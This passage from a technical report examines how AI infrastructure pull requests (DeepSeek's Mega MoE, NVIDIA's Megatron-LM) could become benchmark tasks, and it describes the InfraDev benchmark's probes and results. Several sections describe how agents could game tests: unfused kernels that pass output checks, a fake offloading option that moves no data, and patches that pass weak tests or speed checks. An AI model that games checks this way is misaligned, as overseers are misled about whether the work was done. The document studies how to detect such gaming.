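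To reproduce V2, an agent would have to rewrite most of the library. The task description would need to specify the new interface in detail, because DeepSeek's tests call it, and list the features that V2 drops. For example, V2 no longer supports transfers during decoding that use none of the GPU's processors, a notable feature of the 2025 release. An agent that wasn't told this might spend hours preserving the feature and get no credit.

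The README also lists experimental branches with narrower aims. In one, Tencent's engineers removed a copying step between PyTorch's memory and the communication buffers. In another, Ant Group's engineers overlapped the last expert multiplication with the return of results. These branches would be easier to turn into tasks than the full rewrite.

### How Mega MoE works

Mega MoE carries out five steps in one kernel:

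1. **Dispatch.** Each GPU fetches the tokens for its experts from the other GPUs over NVLink. The tokens travel in FP8.
2. **First linear layer.** The expert multiplies each token by two FP4 matrices, which gives two vectors.
3. **Activation.** The kernel applies a smooth function to one vector and multiplies the result, number by number, by the other vector. This operation is called SwiGLU.
4. **Second linear layer.** Another FP4 matrix turns the product into a vector of the token's original length.
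5. **Combine.** The results go back to the token's original GPU, which adds them up using the router's weights.

A conventional program launches separate kernels for these steps. Each kernel must finish before the next can use its output, so the matrix multiplication units are idle during token transfers, as Machine Heart's *DeepSeek Introduces Mega MoE and FP4 Indexer* explains. DeepSeek's 2025 libraries let engineers use that time to process another part of the batch, but this is difficult when the batch is too small to divide. Mega MoE instead overlaps the transfers with computation from the same layer.

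It does so by dividing the experts into small groups, which DeepSeek calls waves. Once all the tokens for one wave have arrived, the GPU starts computing on them. Meanwhile, the next wave's tokens travel to the GPU and the previous wave's results travel back.

Suppose dispatch takes 30 microseconds, the first linear layer 80, the second 40 and combine 60, with a negligible activation step. The total is 210 microseconds if they run in sequence. An earlier design called Comet overlaps dispatch with the first layer, and the second layer with combine. Even with perfect overlap, it takes 80 + 60 = 140 microseconds, because combine lasts 20 microseconds longer than the second layer and the GPU has nothing else to compute. If the work is split into ten equal waves, the GPU is idle only during the first wave's dispatch (3 microseconds) and the last wave's combine (6 microseconds). Adding the 120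 microseconds of computation in the two layers gives a total of 129 microseconds.

This works only if computation takes at least as long as communication, and DeepSeek derives the condition from the work one expert does on one token. Let h be the length of the token's vector and d the width of the expert's inner layer. The expert's three matrices have h × d entries each, and each entry requires a multiplication and an addition, so the total is 6hd operations. Dispatch sends h bytes in FP8 and combine sends 2h bytes in BF16, or 3h bytes in total, so the ratio is 2d operations per byte. For V4-Pro, the larger model, this is 6,144, so each GB/s of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 TFLOPS of computation.

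DeepSeek measured a dispatch speed of 726 GB/s for DeepEP V2 over NVLink on Blackwell GPUs, which could keep up with about 4,460 TFLOPS of computation. The InfiniBand links between DeepSeek's older nodes run at 50 GB/s, enough for only 307 TFLOPS, less than a quarter of what DeepGEMM reached on an H800 in 2025. The 307 TFLOPS figure assumes that every copy of a token crosses InfiniBand separately, which DeepEP avoids, but the difference in speed helps explain why Mega MoE communicates over NVLink.

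DeepSeek reports that in general inference, the design ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong implementations with separate kernels. It reports speedups of up to 1.96 times where delay matters most, such as when a model generates answers during reinforcement learning.

### Pull request 304 as a task

An agent would start from the April 2026 version of DeepGEMM, just before the merge. The library could already multiply experts' matrices in FP8 and had an FP8 indexer. Neither FP4 nor communication between GPUs appears in DeepSeek's list of earlier updates, so the agent would probably have to add both. The task's builder would have to decide whether to let the agent consult DeepEP, which contains public code for dispatch and combine. DeepSeek's engineers knew that code, since several of them worked on both libraries.

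The task description would have to specify how other programs use the kernel. A caller first allocates a buffer that the GPUs share, then converts the expert weights into the kernel's preferred layout. Before each run, it copies the tokens, their chosen experts and the router's weights into the buffer, then calls `fp8_fp4_mega_moe`. DeepSeek's tests presumably depend on the function names, argument order and number formats.

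The task description could leave out the converted weight layout, because the agent would write both the function that produces it and the kernel that reads it. The description should also omit the waves and how tokens move between GPUs, since working these out is much of the difficulty. DeepSeek has each GPU fetch tokens from the others. If the others sent them instead, they would have to notify the receiver after every small delivery, and those notifications are slow on current hardware.

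DeepSeek's README points to `tests/test_mega_moe.py` for tests, a full example that runs several processes and measures speed. It refers readers to a later pull request, number 316, for benchmark results. The test file may have changed between the merge and that pull request, so a builder should use the version from the merge and check how it tests whether output is correct.

If the tests checked only the output, an agent could pass with a function called `fp8_fp4_mega_moe` that runs the five steps as separate kernels. The builder could prevent this by adding a speed requirement or a hidden test that counts kernel launches. Another hidden test could check whether a token's output stays identical, bit for bit, when its position in the batch changes. DeepSeek names this as a design goal for V4's kernels, but the builder should confirm that the reference patch meets it before adding this test.

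Grading would require Blackwell GPUs. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* lists Mega MoE as available only on that generation. Two GPUs connected by NVLink should be enough to test the communication, and a node with eight would be closer to real use. Unlike Tencent's 2025 change to DeepEP, Mega MoE does not need several nodes. The agent would also need the same hardware while it worked, because it could not tune the kernel without running it. An attempt might last many hours and the final tests a few minutes, so most of the cost would come from the attempt.

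Speed is harder to judge than correctness. DeepSeek does not identify the implementations it measured its speedups against, so a builder would have to measure a baseline. Suppose the separate kernels take 300 microseconds, the reference patch 180 and the agent's patch 200. The agent's kernel is 1.5 times as fast as the baseline and reaches 90% of the reference's speed. It would pass a threshold of 85% but not one of 95%, so the resolved rate depends partly on which threshold the builder chooses. Publishing the speed ratio as well would let readers apply their own.

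The builder would also need to test several batch sizes and uneven distributions of tokens, because an agent could tune its kernel for a single case. Timings may vary even on one machine. DeepSeek found that heavily fused kernels load the GPU's processors, memory and network at once, which may make the GPU slow down to stay within its power limit. Alternating runs of the agent's patch and the reference patch would make the comparison fairer.

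Models trained on data from after April 2026 may also have seen the solution, and the V4 report explains its main ideas.

### The smaller tasks inside the pull request

Besides Mega MoE and the indexer, DeepSeek lists several other additions in pull request 304, including a kernel that multiplies FP8 by FP4 matrices, faster compilation, and PDL, which lets a kernel begin launching before the previous one has finished. If a builder treated the whole merge as one task, an agent that completed everything except the combine step would score the same as one that wrote nothing.

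The FP4 indexer would make a good task of its own. It scores each earlier cache entry by comparing the entry's key with several query vectors from the current token, setting negative results to zero and adding up the rest using learned weights. If two comparisons give 3 and −1 and their weights are 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.5. At a context of a million tokens, V4's indexer chooses 512 of about 256,000 compressed entries, according to LMSYS. DeepSeek's README gives the formula for the FP8 version, whose code provides a starting point. One GPU can run the calculation, but a builder would still need to decide how much error from FP4 to allow.

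Mega MoE could also yield a series of tasks. An agent might first write the FP8-by-FP4 multiplication on one GPU, then fuse the activation into it, then fuse dispatch with the first layer and the second layer with the combine step. Finally, it would fuse everything into one kernel and add the waves. AMD's documentation for its own version describes a two-stage design that stops short of full fusion, so that training can overlap the stages with communication between copies of the model. DeepSeek's engineers may have gone through similar steps, but they published the finished kernel as part of a single pull request, so a task builder would probably have to reconstruct the steps and write the tests.

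The failed attempts are harder to reconstruct. DeepSeek's explanation of why GPUs fetch tokens suggests that its engineers tried having GPUs send them, or at least estimated how that would perform. Evaluators could use a record of that work to test whether an agent can find out why a plausible design is slow, but the V4 report gives only the conclusion.

DeepGEMM's other major updates have a similar form. In July 2025, pull request 112 restructured the library and added support for Blackwell. In September, pull request 200 added the indexer for V3.2, an intermediate model. This suggests that DeepSeek still develops large changes in private and releases them as snapshots, even though it publishes them through pull requests.

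Some earlier work has also lost its value as a task. In July 2025, DeepSeek dropped the script that edited DeepGEMM's compiled code, because NVIDIA's newer compiler made the same improvement automatically. If an agent wrote the script today, it would improve nothing unless the task builder had installed the old compiler.

### The public code and the V4 report

The V4 report covers much more software than DeepSeek released. The table compares its main components with the public code.

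| Component in the V4 report | Public code |
|---|---|
| Mega MoE for NVIDIA GPUs | DeepGEMM; the report links to pull request 304 |
| Mega MoE for Huawei chips | The report gives test results but no link to code |
| Matrix multiplication that does not depend on a token's place in the batch | DeepGEMM, which replaced NVIDIA's standard library throughout V4 |
| Kernels for mixing the outputs of layers | TileKernels, at least in part |
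| Attention over compressed text | An inference implementation published with the model, and kernels in FlashMLA |
| Backward passes that give identical results on every run | The report links to no code |
| Training framework | The report links to no code |

The training framework includes some of the work evaluators would most like to test. For example, V4 uses an optimizer called Muon, which needs the whole gradient matrix to update a layer. The usual way of saving memory splits these matrices among GPUs, so DeepSeek's engineers instead assign whole matrices to GPUs, balancing the load and using less than 10% extra memory. They also had to adapt the DualPipe schedule to the additional vectors that V4 passes between pipeline stages. Evaluators can read about these changes but have no code or tests to build a task from.

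Outside developers had to write their own training code. LMSYS describes how Miles, an open-source reinforcement learning project, added V4 to NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and rebuilt most of the model's operations for its new architecture.

DeepSeek published at least some of its research code before a released model used it. TileKernels and DeepEP V2 both contained kernels for Engram, a technique in which a model looks up stored vectors in large tables, but DeepSeek does not list Engram among V4's main components. LMSYS (2026) discusses where to store these tables in a September post on serving DeepSeek-V4.1.

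SGLang's adoption of the kernels is independent evidence that they work. By V4's launch day, its developers had added Mega MoE, DeepEP, the new FlashMLA kernels and TileLang kernels for mixing layer outputs. Hugging Face also offers Mega MoE in its library. SGLang could serve as an additional test, because an agent that chose a different weight layout might pass DeepGEMM's tests and still break SGLang. SGLang arranges the expert weights so that DeepEP and Mega MoE can share one copy, which saves memory but depends on Mega MoE's layout.

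This adoption does not show that DeepSeek runs the same version. SGLang's developers modified a kernel for mixing layer outputs because it used too little of the GPU on small batches, and DeepSeek may have made its own unpublished changes. Machine Heart reported that DeepSeek described Mega MoE as still under development when it released pull request 304.

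## Megatron-LM before and after NVIDIA moved its development to GitHub

DeepSeek released components of its software but did not release the training framework that joins them. NVIDIA publishes a whole training framework in a repository called Megatron-LM. According to the project's README, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, the repository contains Megatron Core, a library for building and training models, and a set of ready-made training scripts that use the library, also called Megatron-LM. The library includes layers, optimizers, data loaders and the code that divides a model among GPUs. Other directories hold code for inference, reinforcement learning and compressing finished models.

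### How tensor parallelism works

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced the project in 2019, along with the form of tensor parallelism that it still uses. A typical layer multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple function to each number and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Suppose the token is x = (1, 2), the function turns negative numbers into zero, and the matrices are:

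```
A = | 1  0   1  -1 |        B = | 1  0 |
    | 1  1  -1   1 |            | 0  1 |
                                | 2  1 |
                                | 1  2 |
```

On one GPU, x times A gives (3, 2, −1, 1). The function changes this to (3, 2, 0, 1), and multiplying by B gives (4, 4). With two GPUs, each holds half the columns of A and the matching rows of B.

| Step | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|
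| Part of A | Columns 1 and 2 | Columns 3 and 4 |
| Part of B | Rows 1 and 2 | Rows 3 and 4 |
| x times its part of A | (3, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| After the function | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Times its part of B | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The GPUs then add their results and get (4, 4), as before. Each GPU stores half the parameters, and the two exchange data only once.

Splitting A by rows instead would require a second exchange between the GPUs. GPU 1 would compute (1, 0, 1, −1) and GPU 2 would compute (2, 2, −2, 2), and they would have to add these vectors before applying the function. Adding the results only after applying the function would give (3, 2, 1, 2) instead of (3, 2, 0, 1).

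Some mistakes appear only when the code runs on several GPUs, as with averaged gradients. Suppose the layer also adds a fixed vector, (1, 1), to its output, so the right answer is (5, 5). If each GPU adds the vector to its own partial result, the total is (6, 6), but a test on one GPU would still give (5, 5).

Megatron-LM combines this method with the other kinds of parallelism. THUDM's *Megatron-LM & Megatron-Core*, a copy of the repository with NVIDIA's 2024 README, includes an example script that trains a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs. The script uses 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism, so the GPUs hold eight copies of the model. The method is still developing. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training trillion-parameter models, cites an implementation in Megatron Core.

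### The years as a mirror

NVIDIA's engineers used to develop Megatron-LM in private and copy their changes to GitHub. NVIDIA's *Contributing to Megatron-LM* says the project "recently migrated from an internal repository", and the public history contains traces of that repository from years earlier. On NVIDIA's *Releases* page, the message for version 2.5 ends with "See merge request ADLR/megatron-lm!298", and the message for version 23.04 ends with the same line but the number 598. "Merge request" is GitLab's name for a pull request, and companies can run GitLab on their own servers. ADLR stands for Applied Deep Learning Research, an NVIDIA research group.

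Changes also moved from GitHub into NVIDIA's private repository. A copy of Megatron-LM at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) has a tag for version 2.4, dated 15 May 2021, on a commit with the message "Merge branch 'github-main' into 'main'". The branch name suggests that NVIDIA's engineers collected changes from GitHub on a separate branch and then merged them into their main internal version. An outsider's correction would therefore have passed through the private repository before it appeared in the next public copy. It is unclear from the message how many corrections took that route.

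The automated tests ran in private too. In a test configuration from 2024, NVIDIA specified a machine with eight L40S GPUs for the unit tests, which check individual parts of the program. These tests used a container image (a package with a program and the libraries it needs) from an internal server. The longer functional tests, which train a small model, relied on templates from NVIDIA's other private projects. Outsiders could read the tests but couldn't see the results or download the image.

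Megatron-LM was still a better source of tasks in this period than a snapshot release. Its public history recorded individual merges, so a task builder could recover the code before a change, the change itself and any tests that came with it. However, the builder would have had little explanation of the change. The public message for merge request 598, for example, was "Add pip package for megatron.core". The builder would have to work out the requirements from the code, and might then describe the engineer's solution instead of the problem.

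The missing review discussion would also have helped with grading. For example, a reviewer might have noticed that a new feature failed when the number of layers did not divide evenly among the GPUs, and the engineer might have fixed it without adding a test. The builder could have turned the reviewer's comment into a good hidden probe, a test for a requirement that the official tests do not check. With only the final code, she might never think of that case.

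Without test logs, she also has no record of which tests passed at the time. If an old test fails on her machine, the cause could be a newer version of PyTorch, a different GPU or a fault that NVIDIA's engineers already knew about. She can drop the tests that the reference patch fails, but each dropped test leaves more of the change unchecked.

### The public development of Megatron Core

In October 2025, NVIDIA opened a branch called dev for experimental features. In December, it announced that Megatron Core development had moved to GitHub and that "All development and CI now happens in the open." CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of proposed changes.

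The dev branch has lighter rules than main. NVIDIA asks for passing tests and approval from one owner of the affected code and one approver for the branch. It also plans to drop experimental features that don't become stable within six months. A nightly process copies changes from main to dev, according to one of NVIDIA's guides in the repository.

If engineers develop a feature on the dev branch and later add it to main, the answer to a task that asks an agent to add that feature to main is already public on dev. A task builder would have to remove the dev branch and any later history from the agent's copy of the repository. NVIDIA's notes for Megatron Core 0.18.0 list a feature with "[Main]" in its title, which may indicate that dev has its own version.

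Changes to Megatron Core now go through public review. Every pull request starts as a draft, according to NVIDIA's *How to Submit a PR*. When the author marks it as ready, the system assigns the reviewer on duty and notifies experts on the affected files. After the experts approve, other reviewers make a lighter final check, and a member of the project's engineering group can merge the pull request. Changes outside Megatron Core skip the final check.

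These rules determine who must approve a change but not how closely reviewers examine it. A task builder has to check how thoroughly each pull request was reviewed, since some may contain a detailed technical discussion and others only an approval. The builder also has to look for references to internal bug trackers, because an agent that can't read them would be missing part of the problem.

The version 0.18.0 notes list each pull request with its number and its author's account. The changes come from individual accounts instead of a single company account. Some account names include "nvidia", but most do not identify an employer. Pull request 4257 updates the schedule of engineers on duty, a routine change that NVIDIA would have little reason to publish if its engineers still worked mainly in a private repository.

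The notes also show some mistakes. Pull request 4134 added an input for diffusion models, which generate images or video, and pull request 4270 removed it. When the GitHub repository was a mirror, engineers might have settled such a problem before publishing the code. Now someone building an evaluation task can see that the change was removed, and should find out why before using it as a reference solution.

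NVIDIA's rules tell outside contributors to put each feature or fix in its own commit and leave unrelated code alone, which also suits evaluation. The issue tracker is less tidy because its backlog goes back years. NVIDIA asks people to retest older problems and may close an issue if no one replies, so a closed issue may not have been fixed. Anyone who builds tasks by pairing issues with changes, as SWE-bench does, has to confirm that the change solves the problem.

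### What the tests check and where they run

*CI/CD Guide*, by Petrakian of NVIDIA, explains how the company tests these changes. The guide is a skill, a file of instructions that coding agents can load for a particular job. How much testing a change gets depends on the label an engineer attaches to the pull request.

| Label | Tests |
|---|---|
| None | A small selection, with five repetitions |
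| Run tests | A wider selection that trains for 4 steps and does not compare the results with earlier ones |
| Run functional tests | The wider selection with five repetitions, training for 100 steps and comparing the results with recorded ones |

Engineers call the recorded results golden values. They might include the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, after each training step. Petrakian recommends the 4-step tests for most changes and the 100-step tests for changes that could affect the model's calculations. The pipeline also runs the wider selection once just before a merge, without the 4-step shortcut.

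The 4-step tests mainly show that the program runs. An agent could introduce a small error in a gradient and still pass them. Golden values are a stricter check, but they can be hard to use in a benchmark. When engineers add a new test, they generate its golden values with their own code, so any error in that code becomes part of the expected answer. Different GPUs can also round numbers differently, so a correct patch might fail to match the recorded values on a benchmark builder's machine.

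Builders can now download detailed logs for each GPU from GitHub. They can see which test failed, what the engineer changed and whether the next attempt passed. GitHub keeps logs in public repositories for at most 90 days, so builders need to collect them soon after the tests run.

Some testing is still private. The guide describes a script that copies an engineer's branch to an internal GitLab server and starts tests there. In an earlier version, NVIDIA gives the internal repository's address as ADLR/Megatron-LM, the name used in the old merge messages. Engineers used to copy finished work from this repository to GitHub, and they can now send unfinished work to it for testing. NVIDIA's claim that all testing happens in the open is therefore too strong, though the script's existence does not show how often engineers use it.

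Outsiders also have less access to some of the public tests. The pipeline runs tests on GB200s, a recent generation of NVIDIA hardware, only for the project's maintainers. For the software environment, NVIDIA lets employees download a container image from the internal server, while everyone else has to build one. The instructions for building it are public, however, so task builders no longer have to guess which libraries the engineers used.

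Megatron-LM has therefore been developed mainly in public since December 2025, with some private testing. Earlier commits date from when the repository was a mirror. Changes made after the move are a better starting point for a task builder who wants both the code and the review discussion, and models are less likely to have seen them in training. *InfraDev* draws its Megatron-LM tasks from a pool of pull requests that starts in January 2025, eleven months before the move.

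### NVIDIA's use of Megatron-LM for its own models

NVIDIA names Megatron-LM as the pre-training software for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of its Nemotron models, which are its main language models. This matters to evaluators because the public development process would be of limited value if NVIDIA trained its own models with other software. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. On its model card, NVIDIA (2026) dates the model's development from December 2025 to April 2026, so the work began in the month when NVIDIA announced the move to GitHub.

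NVIDIA also used Megatron for later stages of training. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the technical report for a model that handles text, images and sound, the framework was used for all of the model's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The report links to the public Megatron-LM repository and describes runs on 32 to 128 nodes of H100 GPUs, with 2-way tensor and 32-way expert parallelism.

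Some people work on both the framework and the models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, credits Shoeybi and Patwary, listed first and second on the 2019 Megatron paper, with work on both training data and model architecture. It lists contributors to pre-training software separately.

This is stronger evidence than DeepSeek gave for its training code, because NVIDIA names a complete framework and links to it. But NVIDIA does not specify which version it used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and its engineers may have worked from a private branch with changes that they published later or not at all. NVIDIA also used separate projects, NeMo RL and NeMo Gym, for reinforcement learning, and another of its open-source libraries, Transformer Engine, for low-precision matrix multiplications.

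Nemotron also differs from the most capable confidential models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report, compares the model's speed and accuracy with those of other openly available models, such as Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. Megatron-LM's history is good evidence of how NVIDIA builds its models, but less direct evidence about companies such as OpenAI, whose code may be organised quite differently.

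### A training failure outside the tests

The same report describes a problem that would make a valuable evaluation task but would be hard to reconstruct from commits. After about 8 trillion tokens of training, Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss began to rise. NVIDIA's engineers traced this to a change in gradient precision. To speed up communication between GPUs, they had switched some gradients from FP32, which uses four bytes per number, to BF16, which uses two.

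The change affected the output layer, where the model predicts the next token. Nemotron 3 Ultra also has two components that predict tokens further ahead and share this layer. Each one's loss counts for only 0.05 as much as the main loss, so its gradients are small. BF16 cannot represent small differences between larger numbers. Near 1, its possible values are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to 1 still gives 1. The small gradients effectively disappeared when the program added them to the larger gradients from the main loss.

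The loss for one of these components became unstable before the main loss did, which gave the engineers a clue. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32, and training stabilized.

A 100-step test could hardly have revealed this. In a later phase of training, the model processed about 25 million tokens per step, so 100 steps would cover 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the tokens processed before the failure. An evaluator could try to reproduce the problem in a small model by making one component's gradients very small, then ask an agent to find the cause. The evaluator would have to design that experiment, because a commit that restored FP32 would contain the fix but not the investigation that led to it.

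Training failed again at around 16 trillion tokens. This time NVIDIA's engineers never found the cause, so evaluators have no known answer against which to grade an agent's explanation of the failure. The engineers got past the problem by lowering the learning rate earlier, which made each update to the model smaller, and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

### Other developers and private forks

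Other teams also train large models with Megatron. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. The team used Miles to coordinate SGLang, which generated the model's answers, with Megatron-LM, which updated the model. They combined tensor, pipeline, context and expert parallelism. Context parallelism splits a long text among several GPUs.

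Some developers maintain their own versions of Megatron-LM. According to its documentation, Baidu's LoongForge keeps its changes to Megatron-LM in a separate repository called Loong-Megatron and its changes to Transformer Engine as patch files. THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University, also has a public fork, but this does not prove that the group trained a particular model with the code, since anyone can copy the repository on GitHub.

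The public learns of a private fork only if its owner mentions it, as DeepSeek did with its fork of vLLM. Other companies may have changed Megatron just as heavily, and tasks from the public repository would not cover those changes.

### Work for customers

NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to develop Megatron. It sells the GPUs that the library runs on, and it offers Megatron Core on its product page to teams that want to "build custom systems". In 2024 it advertised formal product support, with regular releases and stable interfaces. A task builder might object that the history reflects customers' needs more than NVIDIA's own research.

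Parts of the history do fit this description. NVIDIA's news list mentions features for DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which other companies developed. The README also reports a speed test of a 462-billion-parameter model on 6,144 H100s, but NVIDIA did not train that model to completion. The test shows potential customers what the library can do but provides little information about how NVIDIA trains Nemotron.

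But Nemotron 3 Ultra shows that NVIDIA depends on the library too, so the objection applies to some changes more than others. A faster expert layer could help both NVIDIA and its customers, while a converter for another company's model may help only customers. Customer work can also make good tasks, since many customers are AI developers with similar training problems.

A builder who wants tasks close to NVIDIA's own practice could start with features described in the Nemotron reports. Nemotron 3 Ultra combines attention with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a cache that grows with it. The model also routes compressed versions of tokens to its experts, and NVIDIA trained it mostly in NVFP4, the company's 4-bit number format. Changes to the Megatron code for these features would be more clearly connected to a model NVIDIA trained than randomly chosen pull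 requests would be.

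## InfraDev: Megatron-LM pull requests turned into graded tasks

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues published InfraDev, a benchmark of 36 tasks from the public histories of three projects. Nineteen tasks come from Megatron-LM, ten from the inference engine vLLM, and seven from verl, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning. In each task, an agent works on a machine with eight GPUs and must build something that the project's engineers have already built and merged.

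Deng and colleagues tested six models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, resolved 14 of the 36 tasks (38.9%), including 10 of the 19 from Megatron-LM (52.6%). Graded only on the developers' own tests, it would have resolved 13 of the 19 (68.4%), but three of those patches failed the hidden probes that Deng and colleagues added to cover gaps in the developers' tests.

### Which changes became tasks

Deng and colleagues began with 21,389 merged pull requests from the three projects. They kept those that changed at least 1,000 lines, added tests and had not later been reverted, then chose from these by hand. About one pull request in 600 became a task.

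The release notes for Megatron Core 0.18.0 list many changes that an evaluator would learn little from, which helps explain why so few pull requests survive. Pull request 4277 corrects a typo in an earlier pull request, and 4228 moves to a newer version of DeepEP. Dozens of others update documentation or maintain the automated tests.

But the 1,000-line threshold also tends to exclude short changes that took a long investigation. The same notes list pull request 4609, which fixes a fault that corrupted gradients when the program overlapped communication with other work, and 4433, which fixes faults that altered the loss curves of some mixture-of-experts models. An engineer may need days to find such a fault but only a few lines to fix it. Only one of InfraDev's 36 tasks is a bug fix, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can build a large feature to a written specification. It provides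 almost no evidence on whether an agent could trace a fault like the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra's gradients.

The tasks were chosen by hand, so they are not a random sample of the work on these projects. GPT-6 Sol's resolved rate of 52.6% therefore does not mean that it could do half of the engineering on Megatron-LM.

The pool of pull requests goes back to January 2025, but NVIDIA merged all 19 of the Megatron-LM changes within five months. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order people open them, so the numbers give approximate dates. Number 2690 was open on 17 December 2025, and an automatic notice on its page still described the project as "transitioning" to GitHub (NVIDIA, 2025). An engineer requested reviews of number 4070 on 31 March 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Of five Megatron-LM tasks that Deng and colleagues use as examples, engineers therefore opened 1913, 1989 and 2440 before mid-December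 and 3213 and 3922 afterwards.

If pull request numbers rose at a steady pace, number 3922 was opened about 20 March. NVIDIA cannot have merged it before it was opened, so the five months began in late October 2025 at the earliest. The tasks come from around the time of the move to GitHub and later, and some of the work began before the move was complete.

The move may explain why the tasks are so recent. Before it, NVIDIA's engineers copied finished work to GitHub, so a change often had no public pull request and could not have entered the pool. This explanation is inferred from the dates, and Deng and colleagues may also have preferred recent changes because models are less likely to have seen them in training.

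### What the developers' tests left unchecked

The developers wrote no test of a numerical result for 24 of the 36 changes. They made 15 of the changes to improve performance, but wrote no test of the promised saving for 13 of these.

Pull request 1913 shows how much such tests can miss. It concerns activation offloading, which NVIDIA's *Fine-Grained Activation Offloading* describes. During the forward pass, a GPU keeps intermediate results called activations, which it needs again in the backward pass. For a very large model, they can fill the GPU's memory. Offloading moves some of them to the host machine's memory and brings them back in time for the backward pass.

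Suppose a layer's activations hold 8,192 numbers for each of 4,096 tokens, at two bytes per number. Offloading them should move 67 million bytes off the GPU. An agent could add an offloading option that the configuration accepts but that never moves any data. The model's outputs and gradients would still match the original model's, so a test that compared them would pass, but the GPU would still run out of memory. InfraDev's probe for this task measures how many bytes move and compares the result with a number calculated from the task.

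The developers had less need for such a test. The engineer who wrote the feature could measure the memory herself, her reviewers could read the code, and NVIDIA's longer functional tests compare training losses with recorded values. The tests merged with the change mainly had to catch later changes that broke her implementation, but a benchmark builder uses them to judge code that no reviewer has read.

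Other benchmarks have the same weakness. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, whose tests also come from merged pull requests. They ran stronger tests, written by a language model, on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

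Measuring the promised saving is not enough either. In *ISO-Bench*, Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built 54 tasks from merged changes that had made vLLM or SGLang faster. They warn that an agent can pass a speed test without making the intended change, so they also had a language model judge whether each patch addressed the right bottleneck. On the project's website, *ISO-Bench* (2026), they report that speed measurements alone overestimated the agents by up to 20%.

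### How Deng and colleagues made the probes and prompts

Deng and colleagues used an AI agent to write both the hidden probes and the task descriptions. One example is pull request 2440, which adds sparse attention to Megatron-LM, apparently in the form DeepSeek introduced with V3.2.

*deepseek sparse attention* (2025) explains that the main attention step reads only the earlier tokens that the indexer scores highest. NVIDIA's kernel documentation, *DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA)*, lists scoring, token selection and the recomputation of scores for the training loss as separate operations, and an agent can make a mistake in any of them.

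The training loss trains the indexer to match the main attention's distribution over tokens. According to *6.2 DSA Continued Pre-Training*, DeepSeek turns both sets of scores into probabilities and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the main attention gives token *i* the probability p(i) and the indexer gives it q(i), the divergence is the sum of p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i)) over all tokens. For three tokens with main probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and indexer probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.18. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical.

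The procedure has five main steps.

1. **Write the probes.** Numerical probes compare a result with a trustworthy reference. For pull request 2440, the probe recomputes sparse attention with plain loops and 64-bit numbers, which is slow but easy to verify. Behavioural probes measure an effect, such as the bytes moved in pull request 1913.
2. **Write wrong solutions.** The agent writes adversarial patches, each of which breaks a promise of the original change but does at least as well as the reference patch on the official tests. For sparse attention, one such patch might choose the right tokens but weight them incorrectly. There is also a hollow patch, a copy of the reference patch in which every new function raises an error.
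3. **Check the probes.** Every probe must pass on the reference patch in three consecutive runs. It must fail on the pre-change snapshot, the hollow patch and the adversarial patches. If the agent cannot produce acceptable probes within a fixed number of rounds, the task keeps only its official tests.
4. **Write the prompt.** The agent describes what the change does, why the developers wanted it and which behaviour it must support, leaving out the algorithms and formulas. An "interface contract" gives the names, arguments, data shapes and settings that the tests use.
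5. **Run and grade.** The agent being evaluated works without human help and receives none of the official tests or probes. Deng and colleagues then grade its patch with both.

The hollow patch catches probes that check too little. A probe that only checked whether a function called `indexer_loss` existed would pass on the reference patch and fail on the snapshot, as a good probe should. It would also pass on the hollow patch, where the function exists but does nothing useful, so Deng and colleagues would reject the probe.

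Every probe must fail on the snapshot, so no probe can check that older features still work, since that check would already pass before the change. Only the official tests can catch an agent that damages existing behaviour, and their coverage of it may have the same kinds of gaps.

The prompts remove part of a human engineer's work. The template lists the files to change and the purpose of each, so an agent does not have to work out where in Megatron-LM a feature belongs. The contract also specifies how the new code connects to the rest of the program. Reviewers might reject an engineer's first attempt at these decisions. Deng and colleagues argue that the prompt does not reveal the implementation, because the best agent resolved only 52.6% of the Megatron-LM tasks. This is weak support, since a prompt could reveal much of the implementation and still leave a difficult task.

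### Results on Megatron-LM and the other projects

The table lists the six models. Its counts follow from the percentages that Deng and colleagues report.

| Model | Megatron-LM, official tests only | Megatron-LM, with probes | All 36 tasks, with probes | Megatron-LM tests passed | Minutes per Megatron-LM task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 13 (68.4%) | 10 (52.6%) | 14 (38.9%) | 80.6% | 50.4 |
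| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 (52.6%) | 8 (42.1%) | 11 (30.6%) | 80.1% | 71.6 |
| HY4 preview | 10 (52.6%) | 8 (42.1%) | 13 (36.1%) | 91.0% | 137.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 (52.6%) | 8 (42.1%) | 11 (30.6%) | 78.0% | 103.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 (42.1%) | 6 (31.6%) | 11 (30.6%) | 77.0% | 148.1 |
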